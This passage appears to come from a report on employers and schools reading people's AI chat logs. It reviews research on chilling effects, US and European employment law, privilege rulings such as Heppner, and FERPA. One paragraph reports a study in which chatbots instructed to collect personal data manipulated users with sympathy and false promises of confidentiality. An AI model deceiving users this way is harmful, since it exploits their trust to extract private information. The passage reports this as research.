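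The survey's questionnaire made it clear that parents would hear only about contraceptives, but 11% of the girls still said they would stop or delay tests and treatment for sexually transmitted infections. Similarly, if a church announces that it will open conversations only when someone may be in danger, some members will probably conclude that it reads everything.

The medical news site MDedge reported on a later, more reassuring national survey of 1,526 girls at publicly funded clinics in 33 states. Most said they would keep using the clinic or turn to over-the-counter contraceptives such as condoms. About 60% said their parents already knew they went to a clinic. These girls had less to fear from a letter home, so the averages may hide a strong reaction among the rest.

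After Connecticut dropped its requirement for parental consent to HIV testing, visits to publicly funded test sites by people aged 13 to 17 rose from 656 in the year before the change to 965 in the year after, according to *The impact of parental consent on the HIV testing of minors* (Meehan, Hansen and Klein, 1997). The number of tests doubled, and among high-risk minors both visits and tests tripled. Without a comparison state, it's hard to know how much of this was due to the law. A consent requirement also lets a parent refuse the test, while someone who reads a log only finds out what was written. But the rise was steepest among the teenagers who most needed the test, which wouldn't have happened if the rule had frightened people at random.

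Many young people want an adult to notice that they're in trouble. Danzo, Abler and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding adolescents' perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 12 to 18 who had experienced suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Nearly all were comfortable with a doctor asking about it or thought that asking was important, and some took it as a sign that the doctor cared. But they also feared their parents' reaction, and some had filled in the questionnaire with a parent beside them. One described "debating whether you should lie or not".

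Adults also aren't always honest on questionnaires. Danzo and colleagues cite earlier research on patients who attempted suicide about a week after completing a depression questionnaire. A quarter of them had answered "Not at all" to the question about suicidal thoughts. This is the best argument for reading logs, since someone who lies on a form may tell a chatbot the truth. But once people know that their doctor reads the log, they may lie to the chatbot too.

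Students have mixed feelings even about help with ordinary schoolwork. In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026), university students considered systems that detect when someone is struggling. They worried most often about being constantly observed, and some expected to be embarrassed if the system called the teacher over. In a class of eight, everyone would see which student the teacher went to.

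The largest studies of behaviour concern what people look up. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, about the American government's mass surveillance of the internet. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tracked traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views fell suddenly after the revelations, by roughly 20% to 30% depending on the method. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. Searches that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government fell too, but by less. Outside the United States, personally sensitive searches also fell.

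The drop could have other explanations. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably raised interest in terrorism, which would have faded by the summer anyway. The Wikipedia counts available at the time left out readers on the mobile site, a growing share of the total. Google's data measure how popular a search is relative to others, not how many people made it. These problems make the size of the drop uncertain, though a sudden change in June is harder to explain this way. The bigger problem for a parish or a charity is that findings about an intelligence agency may not apply to a priest. The agency has far more power, but parishioners expect to see their priest on Sunday and hardly any expect to meet someone from the agency.

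### Behaving better

Research on electronic monitoring at work gives institutions little reason to expect that announcing a reader will improve behaviour, though they usually hope it will. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) combined 94 samples totalling 23,461 people and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. It also found more stress among monitored workers. Attitudes were better where employers monitored openly and less invasively.

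Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) reached similar results in a meta-analysis of 70 samples. The correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. For stress it was 0.11, and for counterproductive behaviour, such as slacking off or breaking rules, it was 0.09. The harm is also small, since a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in stress. These studies mostly concern the monitoring of output and activity, such as calls and keystrokes, so their results may not apply to the reading of private questions. An average across many workplaces can also hide a few people who mind very much.

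Opinions in classrooms vary. Nagashima et al. (2026) found in *Mind the Trust Gap* that some teachers thought AI monitoring might motivate pupils, while pupils were generally worried about unnecessary pressure and judgement. Experienced teachers suspected that much depended on whether pupils trusted them. In *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), a study of a university design class, one student argued that handing in chat logs makes dishonesty harder even if the instructor only skims them. Almost all the participants found handing in logs tedious, and two gave candid accounts that help explain why students omit them.

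The Center for Democracy & Technology's 2021 survey found that 80% of students are more careful about what they search for when they know someone is monitoring them. That caution could stop a student from looking for violent videos, which a school might count as a success, but it could also stop a student from looking up what to do about a violent father.

In the national survey of girls at family planning clinics, about 1% said that their only reaction to having to tell their parents would be to stop having sex. Supporters of parental notification might hope for that response.

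Monitoring probably works better on habits that people can give up easily. Staff lose nothing if they stop pasting donors' home addresses into a chat, so a clear rule and an occasional check may be enough. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested it.

### Why people go on confiding anyway

People tell chatbots a great deal even when they doubt that it will stay private, so worry alone doesn't silence them. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average respondents didn't expect them to stay private. Yet 47.0% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35.3% their finances. The Elon University survey found the same mixture of candour and distrust.

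People may not think about privacy while they're busy. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, gave ten computer science students tasks such as drafting emails and summarising text in an imitation of ChatGPT. The students didn't know that the study was about privacy, and in the first session most of them concentrated on the task. In the second session, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send personal details such as a name or an address, and they began to remove or disguise them, sometimes by hand. A warning at the moment of sending seems to change what people write in a way that general worry doesn't. But the session with the panel always came second, so practice could explain some of the change, and the sample was very small.

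A notice in a staff handbook comes long before that moment. Even a conversation about confidentiality may not stay in people's minds. One young patient in Vienna told Kafka and colleagues that therapists touch on it briefly at the start.

The assistant's manner can also make people forget that someone may read what they write. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots, some of which were instructed to collect personal details. These chatbots obtained significantly more personal information than ordinary ones. The most effective approach was to offer sympathy, tell relatable stories and promise confidentiality, and it hardly made people more suspicious. An office assistant has no such instructions, but it may well be sympathetic, and a member could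 think its reassurance came from the institution.

People can also find a forgetful chatbot appealing. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), some people talked to a chatbot that introduced itself as a stranger each time, and others to one that claimed to remember them. The first group felt more comfortable disclosing things about themselves, at least when the emotional conversation came before the factual one. An office assistant that opens every chat with an empty page also seems not to remember the user, even though the log keeps the earlier conversations.

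This weakens the case against having a reader, because an announcement may change what people write for less time than the experiments suggest. It also weakens the idea that members who keep typing have accepted being read, since many of them will have forgotten. If the director mentions at a meeting something that the bookkeeper told only the assistant, the other twelve will probably hear about it that day and may suddenly remember that their own logs can be read.

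### Applying this to an office of fourteen

Some people hold back when they believe that someone who can judge them is watching. Studies have found this among freelancers, teenagers and strangers from Craigslist, and it probably happens with AI logs too. We can't infer from these studies how much people would hold back, because nobody has measured the effect for AI logs and no study used a reader who signs the participants' references or baptised their children.

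People can be more candid with a reader they know if they also trust that reader. The adolescents who talked to Danzo and colleagues found it easier to discuss suicidal thoughts with a doctor they had known and trusted for a long time. Teachers at a parish school may change what they type very little when a priest everyone trusts can read it, but much more when his successor can, even if the settings stay the same.

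Tran and colleagues showed each participant 30 invented cases in which someone obtained their ChatGPT conversations. People objected less if they had given informed consent, or if the conversations were anonymous or had personal details removed. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital, a technology company or a government agency. None of the recipients was the participant's employer or school, however, so people may still object more to a boss. In an office of fourteen, removing names barely hides anyone, so consent is the main remedy left.

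A small institution can't run a trial large enough to show whether being read changes what its staff write. It would need roughly 1,350 people to have a good chance of detecting a gap as big as the one Ford and colleagues found, between 39% and 46.5%. A director could ask the staff whether having their logs read would bother them, but they might not be candid with the person who would do the reading.

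## What employers may read

In most of the United States, an employer that has warned staff may read what they type into an AI assistant through the employer's account. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the employer also needs a good enough reason and may read only what that reason requires. American law doesn't make an employer consider whether staff will then stop asking for help, so a charity's director can read the logs legally and still do the charity a lot of harm.

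Legislatures wrote most of these rules for telephones and email, and courts have barely begun to apply them to AI conversations. As of September, Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, knew of no proven case of an employer disciplining someone for what they typed into a workplace AI tool. Most answers must therefore come from older cases about pagers, webmail and instant messages.

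### Whose account is it?

The main federal statute in the United States is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which restricts intercepting messages in transit and accessing stored ones. Its exceptions are broad. Adem, Mitchell and Pontious point out in *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring* that these exceptions let employers monitor communications on systems the employer owns, which leaves much of today's workplace surveillance outside federal regulation.

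One exception lets an employer intercept a message if one party to it has consented, so a signed policy saying that management may read AI conversations greatly strengthens the employer's position. Another covers the provider of the communication service. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), a federal appeals court held that an insurance company could search an agent's stored email because the company ran the email system.

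With an AI assistant, the charity only subscribes to a service run by OpenAI or Anthropic, and a subscriber isn't always entitled to the text. In 2008 another appeals court held that a paging company had broken the law by giving a city the transcripts of a police officer's messages, even though the city paid for the pager. A chat may be different, because the AI company is arguably the recipient of the message, and a recipient can agree to pass it on. An employer can avoid this legal uncertainty by getting each member's written agreement.

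Employers take a bigger legal risk with personal accounts. Software that records what an employee types into her own ChatGPT account looks more like interception than an export does, and California and some other states require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to its being recorded. Logging in to the account is riskier still. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a federal court in New York held that an employer broke the law by using a webmail login saved on an office computer to read a former employee's email. If the bookkeeper leaves her own account open on the office laptop, the director should close the window without reading it.

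### Is the employer a public body?

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, binds government employers such as a town library. The leading case, *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), involved Jeff Quon, a police sergeant in Ontario, California, who kept exceeding the monthly limit on his pager. His chief wanted to know whether the limit was too low for police work, so he ordered two months of transcripts for Quon and one other employee. An investigator removed the messages Quon had sent or received off duty. Of the 456 messages from his working hours in one month, at most 57 were about work, and some of the others were sexually explicit.

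The Supreme Court held that the search was reasonable because it had a legitimate work purpose and wasn't excessively intrusive. Adem and colleagues note that the Court avoided deciding how much privacy employees can expect on an employer's equipment.

The chief's question was much like the director's question about whether the subscription is worth its price. But the chief searched only two people's messages from two months, while a director who exports everyone's conversations sets no limit, and usage counts would probably answer the question. The Court also said that a search needn't be the least intrusive one possible, so a public employer could probably go somewhat further than the chief did, though it would still be opening a colleague's medical questions to settle a dispute about a bill.

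Private employers don't have to follow the Fourth Amendment, but employees can sue them under state law for invading their privacy. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a private home for abused children in California hid a camera in an office because someone was using a computer there at night to look at pornography. The two women who worked there during the day sued. California's Supreme Court found that the home had intruded on their privacy, but not badly enough to be liable, since it had a serious reason and limited the filming. Adem and colleagues take the case as a warning that covert or continuous surveillance can break the law even when its purpose is legitimate.

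### Have the staff been told?

Several states require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring before it starts. New York employers must give new hires a written notice, which the employee must acknowledge, and post a second notice at work. The law covers "internet access or usage", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 52-C*, so it presumably covers reading what people type to a web-based assistant. It exempts system maintenance that doesn't target a particular person. Fines start at $500 and rise to $3,000 for a third offence.

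Delaware lets employers choose between a one-time notice that the employee acknowledges and an electronic notice on each day the employee uses the employer's email or internet. The daily notice is a nuisance, but research on warnings shown at the moment of typing suggests that people would be more likely to remember it.

From 1 October 2026, Connecticut's amended law requires employers to say where on their premises monitoring may happen as well as what kind it is, according to ADP's *Connecticut Expands Notice Requirements for Electronic Monitoring* (2026). Workplace Privacy Report's *Deadline Imminent for Connecticut's Expanded Electronic Monitoring Law* (2026) mentions chatbots among the tools that may require a new notice. But the law defines monitoring as collecting information "on an employer's premises" (Connecticut General Assembly, *An Act Concerning the Electronic Surveillance of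 Employees*, 2026), so it may not cover a chatbot question that a bookkeeper types at home. Before the amendment, at least, employers could skip the notice if they reasonably suspected illegal conduct and expected monitoring to produce evidence of it, according to J. J. Keller (2024).

Maine's law took effect on 29 July 2026. Employers must tell candidates about surveillance at the interview and remind current staff in writing every year. Staff may refuse to install monitoring software on their own phones, and employers can't punish them for refusing, as the Maine Department of Labor's *Maine State Labor Standards* (2026) explains. The bill became law without the governor's signature, according to the Maine State Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026).

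None of the four states exempts small employers. New York and Delaware cover any firm or association with a place of business in the state, and Connecticut covers any person or firm with employees. *Maine Joins Three Northeastern States Regulating Workplace Electronic Monitoring*, by Gilligan, Silver and colleagues, confirms that Maine's law applies to all employers.

A notice can satisfy these laws while telling staff very little. New York's statute supplies the wording, which says an employer may monitor any and all use at any and all times. A new employee who signs that doesn't learn whether the director reads their chats weekly or never. Courts may also give a vague policy less weight than the employer hoped. In *Stengart v. Loving Care* (2010), a company read emails an employee had exchanged with her lawyer through her personal webmail on a company laptop. New Jersey's Supreme Court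 held that she could still expect those emails to be private, partly because the company's policy was ambiguous.

### What is the employer looking for?

Even with a good notice, an employer can't use the logs for every purpose. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Employers may not spy on this activity or give staff the impression that they are. A director probably breaks the law by searching the logs for "union" or "salary" to see who is causing trouble, or by hinting in a meeting that they know who asked about these topics.

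The act protects *concerted* activity, which means acting with other employees or trying to get them to act. A bookkeeper who asks the assistant whether her salary is fair is doing neither. She has a much stronger claim to protection if she asks it to draft a message inviting her colleagues to compare salaries. The reader can't tell which kind of conversation a log contains without opening it, which is a good reason not to browse the logs. In 2022 the top lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, proposed stricter limits on electronic monitoring, but a successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

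California has gone further by restricting what software may infer about employees. Its governor signed four laws on AI at work on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). One of them, AB 1883, forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict an employee's emotional state, with penalties of up to $500 for each violation. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) defines surveillance tools to include systems that collect employees' communications. The law therefore probably bars a director from running everyone's chats through an AI system that scores them for fear, though it doesn't stop a director from reading the bookkeeper's chat and thinking she sounds frightened.

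It is less clear how the rules apply to software that checks chats for signs of suicidal distress. AB 1883's exception for surveillance tools that ensure safety is so confusingly worded that it may not cover a tool that works by detecting emotions. A California employer should ask its supplier about this before turning such a feature on.

Legislators removed a provision from AB 1883 that would also have stopped employers from using surveillance tools to infer that a worker was engaging in protected activity. Another of the four laws, SB 947, bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based solely on an automated system's output. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other information. SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

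### Which American laws leave out a small office

Laws on what employers may read rarely exempt small employers, but some laws on what employers may do afterwards exempt them. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which can protect an employee with cancer from losing work over it, covers only employers with at least fifteen employees, and the charity has fourteen. If the director reads about the lump and gives the big grant report to someone else, the bookkeeper may have no federal claim, though she would have one if the charity hired one more person and kept them for about five months. Many states have laws that cover smaller employers. New York's human rights law covers every employer, and California's covers those with five or more employees.

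The California Consumer Privacy Act gives employees a right to see the data their employer holds on them, but it has much higher thresholds and does not cover charities.

| Law | Smallest employer it covers | Does it cover a charity with fourteen staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic Communications Privacy Act | Any | Yes |
| Notice laws in New York, Connecticut, Delaware and Maine | Any private employer | Yes, in those states |
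| California's AB 1883 | Any | Yes, in California |
| National Labor Relations Act | Depends on money, not headcount: for most businesses $50,000 a year in trade across state lines, for shops $500,000 in sales, for social-service charities $250,000 in revenue | Probably |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Fifteen employees | No |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | A business with about $26.6 million in revenue, or one that handles personal data on a very large scale | No |

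### Does a European employer have a good enough reason?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers employers of every size in the European Union, and the United Kingdom has kept its own version. An employer with fewer than 250 staff may be able to skip some record-keeping, but not if it monitors people regularly. Opening a member's conversation counts as processing personal data, so the employer needs one of six lawful bases. These are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task and the employer's legitimate interests.

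Consent is usually the wrong choice under the GDPR because it has to be freely given, so the person must be able to refuse without suffering for it and to change their mind later. If the director gives the bookkeeper a consent form, she signs it mostly to keep her job. European regulators have said for years that employees can rarely consent freely to monitoring. An American court would probably accept the same form as consent, because the bookkeeper signed it and went on using the account.

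The bookkeeper is an adult and can ask her private questions on her own phone, but this makes her consent freer only if she doesn't need the assistant for her work. If she does need it, she can't avoid the reader by refusing. Consent works better for a single conversation that a member chooses to show. If the assistant gave the bookkeeper bad advice about a tax form and she asks the director to look at it, nobody needs to worry about the director's power over her.

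Most private employers rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis for reading logs. They have to name a real interest, show that the reading is necessary for it, and weigh it against the employee's interests. Reading logs to find out whether donors' addresses have leaked could pass this test. Reading them to see whether the subscription is worth its price is not necessary, because usage counts would be enough. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a list of recognised interests, such as preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people, for which the employer can skip the weighing, though the reading must still be necessary.

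Health makes this harder. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion, sex life and trade union membership, and an employer's legitimate interests aren't enough to justify processing it. It needs a further ground, such as a duty under employment law. A reader can't know before opening a conversation whether it contains a lump. (Clinics have separate rules for their patients' data.)

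An employer must also carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Systematic monitoring of staff will usually require one. The assessment is a written account of the purpose, the risks and the measures that would reduce them. The charity's might run to three pages. It may be useful mainly because the director has to explain why reading everyone's conversations is necessary, and may find no reason.

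National rules can go further. In Germany, staff can elect a works council in a business with as few as five permanent employees, and the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. In the United Kingdom, the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on monitoring workers in 2023. The regulator advises employers to tell staff what they monitor and why, to choose the least intrusive method, and to do an impact assessment even when one isn't legally required. It considers relying on workers' consent usually inappropriate because employers hold more power, and it accepts secret monitoring only in exceptional cases, such as a suspected crime.

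### The Bărbulescu factors at the charity

*Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017, is the fullest European guide to reading employees' messages. Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer who set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its equipment. It recorded his messages for about a week in July 2007, then asked him about them. When he said he had used the account only for work, the company produced a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life. It dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

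The European court found, by eleven votes to six, that Romania had failed to protect his private life. He knew about the ban on personal use, but his employer hadn't warned him that it might read what he wrote. The judges also held that an employer's rules can't reduce private social life at work to zero, and they listed six factors for national courts to consider. The judgment binds only Romania, but courts in the other Council of Europe countries, including the United Kingdom, take it into account, so it affects employers there too.

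Suppose the director announces at a staff meeting that management may read AI conversations, and a month later exports all of them to see whether the subscription is worth its price. The court's first factor is *notice*, which has to be clear and come before the monitoring. The director did better on this than Bărbulescu's employer. But the bookkeeper can't tell from "management may read" that the director will read everything, including what she typed before the meeting.

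The *extent* of the monitoring counts against the director. The court distinguished between monitoring the flow of messages and reading their content, and also considered how much the employer read, over what period and how many people saw it. Only one person sees the charity's logs, but that person sees the full text of everyone's conversations, with no time limit. The *reason* is weak too, since the court wanted a stronger justification for reading messages than for counting them, and the price of a subscription might justify only counting.

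The next factor is whether a *less intrusive* method would have worked, and one obviously would have. The *consequences* depend on what the director does after reading about the lump, the debt and the hotel bills. Unlike Bărbulescu, the bookkeeper may keep her job and lose only the grant report, but she won't know why and so can't object. There are no *safeguards*. Nobody approves or checks the export, and its only reader is the subject of one of the conversations.

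The director would probably lose on these facts, despite the notice. The debt is the director's best argument, because the charity has a real interest in knowing that the person who handles its money has money problems. But the director learned about the debt from the search and can't use it to justify the search afterwards. The outcome could be different for a narrower search. If £4,000 had gone missing and an uninvolved trustee had approved a search of one person's chats about payments over six weeks, most of the factors would favour the charity.

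### When the question is about the employer

The conversation about the hotel bills is legally the hardest of the three. The bookkeeper asked the charity's own assistant whether the director had committed fraud, and the director can read the question. In the United States, a director who has given proper notice may well be entitled to read it. The labour act probably doesn't protect the bookkeeper, since she was acting alone and the bills aren't about working conditions.

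Whistleblower laws may not help the bookkeeper yet either, because they generally protect people who report wrongdoing. New York's law, for instance, protects an employee who discloses it, or threatens to, to a supervisor or a public body. Asking an assistant a question may not count, so the director might be free to dismiss her for considering a report, even though the law would protect her once she made it. The European Union's whistleblower directive generally requires private organisations to set up a confidential reporting channel only if they have at least 50 workers, so in an office of fourteen, the assistant may be the first place where anyone raises a suspicion.

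Even a director who has done nothing wrong has good reason not to read an employee's conversation with an AI. An employee who sues for retaliation usually has to show that the employer knew she had done something the law protects, such as reporting wrongdoing. A director who never opened the log can truthfully say so. But if the director reads it and dismisses the bookkeeper a few days later for losing the payroll, the director will have difficulty convincing a court that the payroll was the reason. Deleting the log would make things worse, because American courts expect an organisation to keep relevant evidence once it has reason to anticipate a lawsuit.

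In *Employees Are Asking AI About Their Workplace Rights*, Khalili and Barnes (2026) recommend that employers monitor how employees use approved AI platforms and keep legal questions off them unless the employer's attorney is directing the work. Both are lawyers at a firm that advises employers. They have a point about managers, whose chats about how to dismiss someone could later become evidence against the employer. But it's poor advice for other employees. Someone who wonders whether she is owed overtime has no reason to go through her employer's attorney, and a rule against asking could itself interfere with rights that the labour act protects.

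### Heppner and legal privilege

An employee in the bookkeeper's position might hope that the law treats her questions to an AI like a conversation with a lawyer. *Attorney-client privilege* lets people keep confidential communications with their lawyer from the other side in a case. The related *work product* doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. In February, a federal judge in New York issued the country's first ruling on whether either rule covers AI conversations, in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026).

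Prosecutors accuse Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned he was a target, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers hadn't suggested this, but he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home, and Heppner argued that prosecutors couldn't read them.

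Rakoff ruled that they could. Claude isn't a lawyer, so the conversations weren't between a client and his lawyer. They weren't confidential either, since Anthropic's consumer privacy policy allowed it to train on conversations and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff found it a closer question whether Heppner had used Claude to get legal advice, but decided that he hadn't. Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked him to use it, so the question was whether he meant to get legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. If the lawyers had asked, Rakoff added, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. Sending the documents to the lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged. The work product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

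Other courts have given people who use AI more protection. On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan decided *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a woman without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The judge called AI programs "tools, not persons" and held that her material was protected work product. On 30 March, a federal judge in Colorado took a similar view of another person without a lawyer in *Morgan v. V2X*, but barred the parties from putting confidential documents from the case into AI tools whose terms allow training on them.

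State courts have ruled similarly. On 3 June a Texas judge ruled that a non-lawyer's AI conversations could be work product under Texas law, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) describes a New York state judge who threw out a subpoena for someone's ChatGPT records for the same reason. A Dutch ruling was closer to Rakoff's. On 12 June a Rotterdam court considered the case of a suspect who had used ChatGPT to draft a message to his lawyer. According to CMS's *One prompt can cost you privilege*, the decision confirms that people can lose their privilege by using a consumer AI tool.

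The New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege*, a task force report from June, argues that *Heppner* treats Claude as if it were a person. The task force thinks a court should first ask whether the information was already privileged, then whether using software waived the privilege. It also objects to relying on the privacy policy, because email and cloud companies warn customers that they may have to disclose data, and lawyers use their services without losing privilege. The task force accepts that the facts mattered, since Heppner apparently used a free consumer product without supervision. *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, an article from the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association, defends the ruling on the ground that generative AI acts as a participant in the conversation.

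The task force seems right about the privacy policy, because otherwise a draft in Google Docs would be no safer than a chat. But the bookkeeper has no lawyer, so she has no privileged information to protect either way.

*Heppner* also leaves open whether privilege covers conversations with a tool that an employer owns. Providers usually promise business customers not to train on their conversations, so part of Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality doesn't apply. The New York City Bar Association says that no court has yet decided whether this is enough. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that Rakoff's reasoning still applies to some business tools that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. In the United Kingdom, Linklaters' *A waiver of privilege* considers a private workplace tool less likely to endanger privilege, but calls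 the matter untested.

All of this concerns keeping an employer's conversations from outsiders, but the bookkeeper wants to keep hers from someone who has the administrator's password. A promise from OpenAI not to train on her words doesn't stop that person from reading them. Even *Warner* may not protect her, because under that ruling people lose work product protection when they disclose material to their adversary, or in a way likely to reach one. If she sues the charity, it becomes her adversary, and it already has the log.

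Courts have dealt with a similar problem in email. Many follow *In re Asia Global Crossing* (2005), a New York bankruptcy case, to decide whether an employee's emails to a lawyer on the employer's system are privileged. These courts consider whether the employer bans personal use, whether it monitors the system, whether others have a right of access, and whether the employee knew about these rules. A charity that tells employees it reads their AI conversations therefore also weakens their claims to privilege in them. The employee in *Stengart* had a stronger claim because she used her own webmail account.

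The bookkeeper would be wise to phone a lawyer with her question about the hotel bills rather than ask the charity's AI assistant. The director would be wise to give staff this advice before anyone needs it, but may be reluctant to because the director has two hotel bills to explain.

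## What schools may read

Employers can usually keep employees' AI conversations to themselves, but an American school that stores a pupil's conversations may have to show them to the pupil's parents, including anything the pupil wrote about the parents.

The main U.S. federal law is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), which applies to schools that receive money from the U.S. Department of Education. FERPA doesn't forbid schools to read what pupils type, but it limits whom they may show pupils' records to and gives parents a right to see those records. Schools in England have less choice about monitoring pupils, but a 15-year-old there usually has more control over what parents can see.

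### When a chat becomes an education record

FERPA protects *education records*. The regulations, which the U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* sets out in full, define these as records that relate directly to a student and are maintained by the school or someone acting for it. A chat under a pupil's own login plainly relates to that pupil, but it's harder to say whether the school "maintains" it.

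The Supreme Court considered the word "maintain" in *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), a case about pupils who marked each other's papers and called out the grades. It held that the papers weren't education records at that stage, because pupils don't maintain them as a school registrar would. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026), the Court associated the word with a filing cabinet in a records room or "a permanent secure database". A Gemini conversation that Google keeps for 18 months on the school's behalf, and that an administrator can search for, seems close to a record kept in such a database.

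The best argument on the other side comes from a 2009 ruling on email. A federal court in California held that the Tulare County education office had to give a family only the emails about their child that it had printed and filed, reasoning that email is often fleeting. A school could argue the same about a chat that its system deletes after three days. But the Department of Education told school authorities in March 2025 that parents may inspect nearly everything a school maintains about their child, even records outside the "official" file, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

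No court seems to have decided whether a chatbot log is an education record. *Artificial Intelligence and FERPA*, from the American registrars' association (AACRAO), lists the question among the topics of a webinar. The registrar at UW–Madison classifies AI summaries of meetings as education records or private notes depending on how staff use them. Until a court rules, a school should assume that a chat stored under a pupil's name is an education record.

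Private notes are an exception. A reminder that a counsellor writes after reading a chat isn't an education record if nobody else sees it, except perhaps a substitute. The chat log can't qualify for this exception if an administrator can open it.

### Which staff may read it

A school can show an education record, without asking the parents, to staff who have a *legitimate educational interest* in it. Under the department's guidance, that means they need the record to do their job. A counsellor following up a worry about a pupil has such an interest, and so does the teacher who set the exercise, but a football coach who has heard a rumour about the pupil's love life does not.

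The school decides who qualifies and must publish its criteria in a yearly notice to parents. In 2025 the U.S. Department of Education complained that many states and districts didn't seem to be notifying parents properly. The school must also use "reasonable methods" to keep staff out of records they don't need. A school without technical controls can rely on a written policy, but the policy must be effective. If one login opens every chat and the person who wrote the policy holds it, the policy mainly has to restrain that person.

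FERPA also requires a school to record most disclosures to outsiders. It doesn't require a record of access by the school's own staff, so a principal could read pupils' chats every evening without logging it under FERPA.

A police officer who works at the school can count as a school official too, if the officer's work there requires the record. The officer can't pass it on to the police department unless one of FERPA's exceptions applies. The most important exception is for emergencies. If the school identifies an "articulable and significant threat" to someone's health or safety, it may share the information with anyone who needs it to protect that person, and it must document the threat and whom it told.

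### What the vendor must agree to

An AI company can also count as a school official, which is how most schools can lawfully let one hold pupils' records without asking each family. The company must perform a service that the school's own employees would otherwise do. The school must directly control how the company uses and keeps the records, and the company may use them only for the purpose the school gave it. It generally can't sell them or pass them on.

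A signed contract can establish this control, and the department accepts that a product's standard terms of service sometimes can too. Clarke (2026) thinks this is too easy, because a school can make a commercial AI platform a "school official" with one clause and then exercise little oversight. Vendors may also use records more freely after removing the details that identify pupils. Clarke considers the requirements for removing those details minimal, and they protect pupils even less in a school of sixty.

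Ordinary consumer accounts are a bigger problem. Many teachers use free chatbots without their district's approval, according to Axios' *AI in education's potential privacy nightmare* (2025). If a teacher pastes a pupil's file into one, the school has probably disclosed an education record to a company that never agreed to these conditions. The privacy specialist Amelia Vance warned in Education Week (2025) that schools could break FERPA this way. FERPA doesn't apply when a pupil types the same facts into a personal account at home, because the school isn't involved.

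### What parents can read

Parents of a pupil under 18 can ask to inspect the pupil's education records without giving a reason, and the school must let them within 45 days. If a 13-year-old at a public school asks the school's AI assistant what to do when her father hits her mother, and the school stores the chat, her father can probably read it. Either parent has this right, even after a separation, unless the school has evidence of a court order, state law or binding legal document that revokes it.

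FERPA's regulations contain no general exception for disclosures that would endanger a pupil, and the school can't destroy a record once a parent has asked to see it. The school should contact child protection as soon as it learns what she wrote, as state law will often require, and use the 45 days to get legal advice or help the mother obtain a court order. But the school may not discover the chat until it gathers the file for the father.

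A school can avoid much of this by not keeping the chats. FERPA doesn't set a minimum retention period, so a school can delete logs on a regular schedule before anyone asks for them, if state public records rules allow it. If a school keeps every conversation for years in case it might help a pupil, that pupil's parents can ask to see those conversations too.

Parents can also challenge a record they consider inaccurate, misleading or a violation of the pupil's privacy. If the school refuses to change it, they can have a hearing, and if they lose, they can add a statement to the record. This could help if a pupil wrote a story about selling drugs and a reader took it for a confession.

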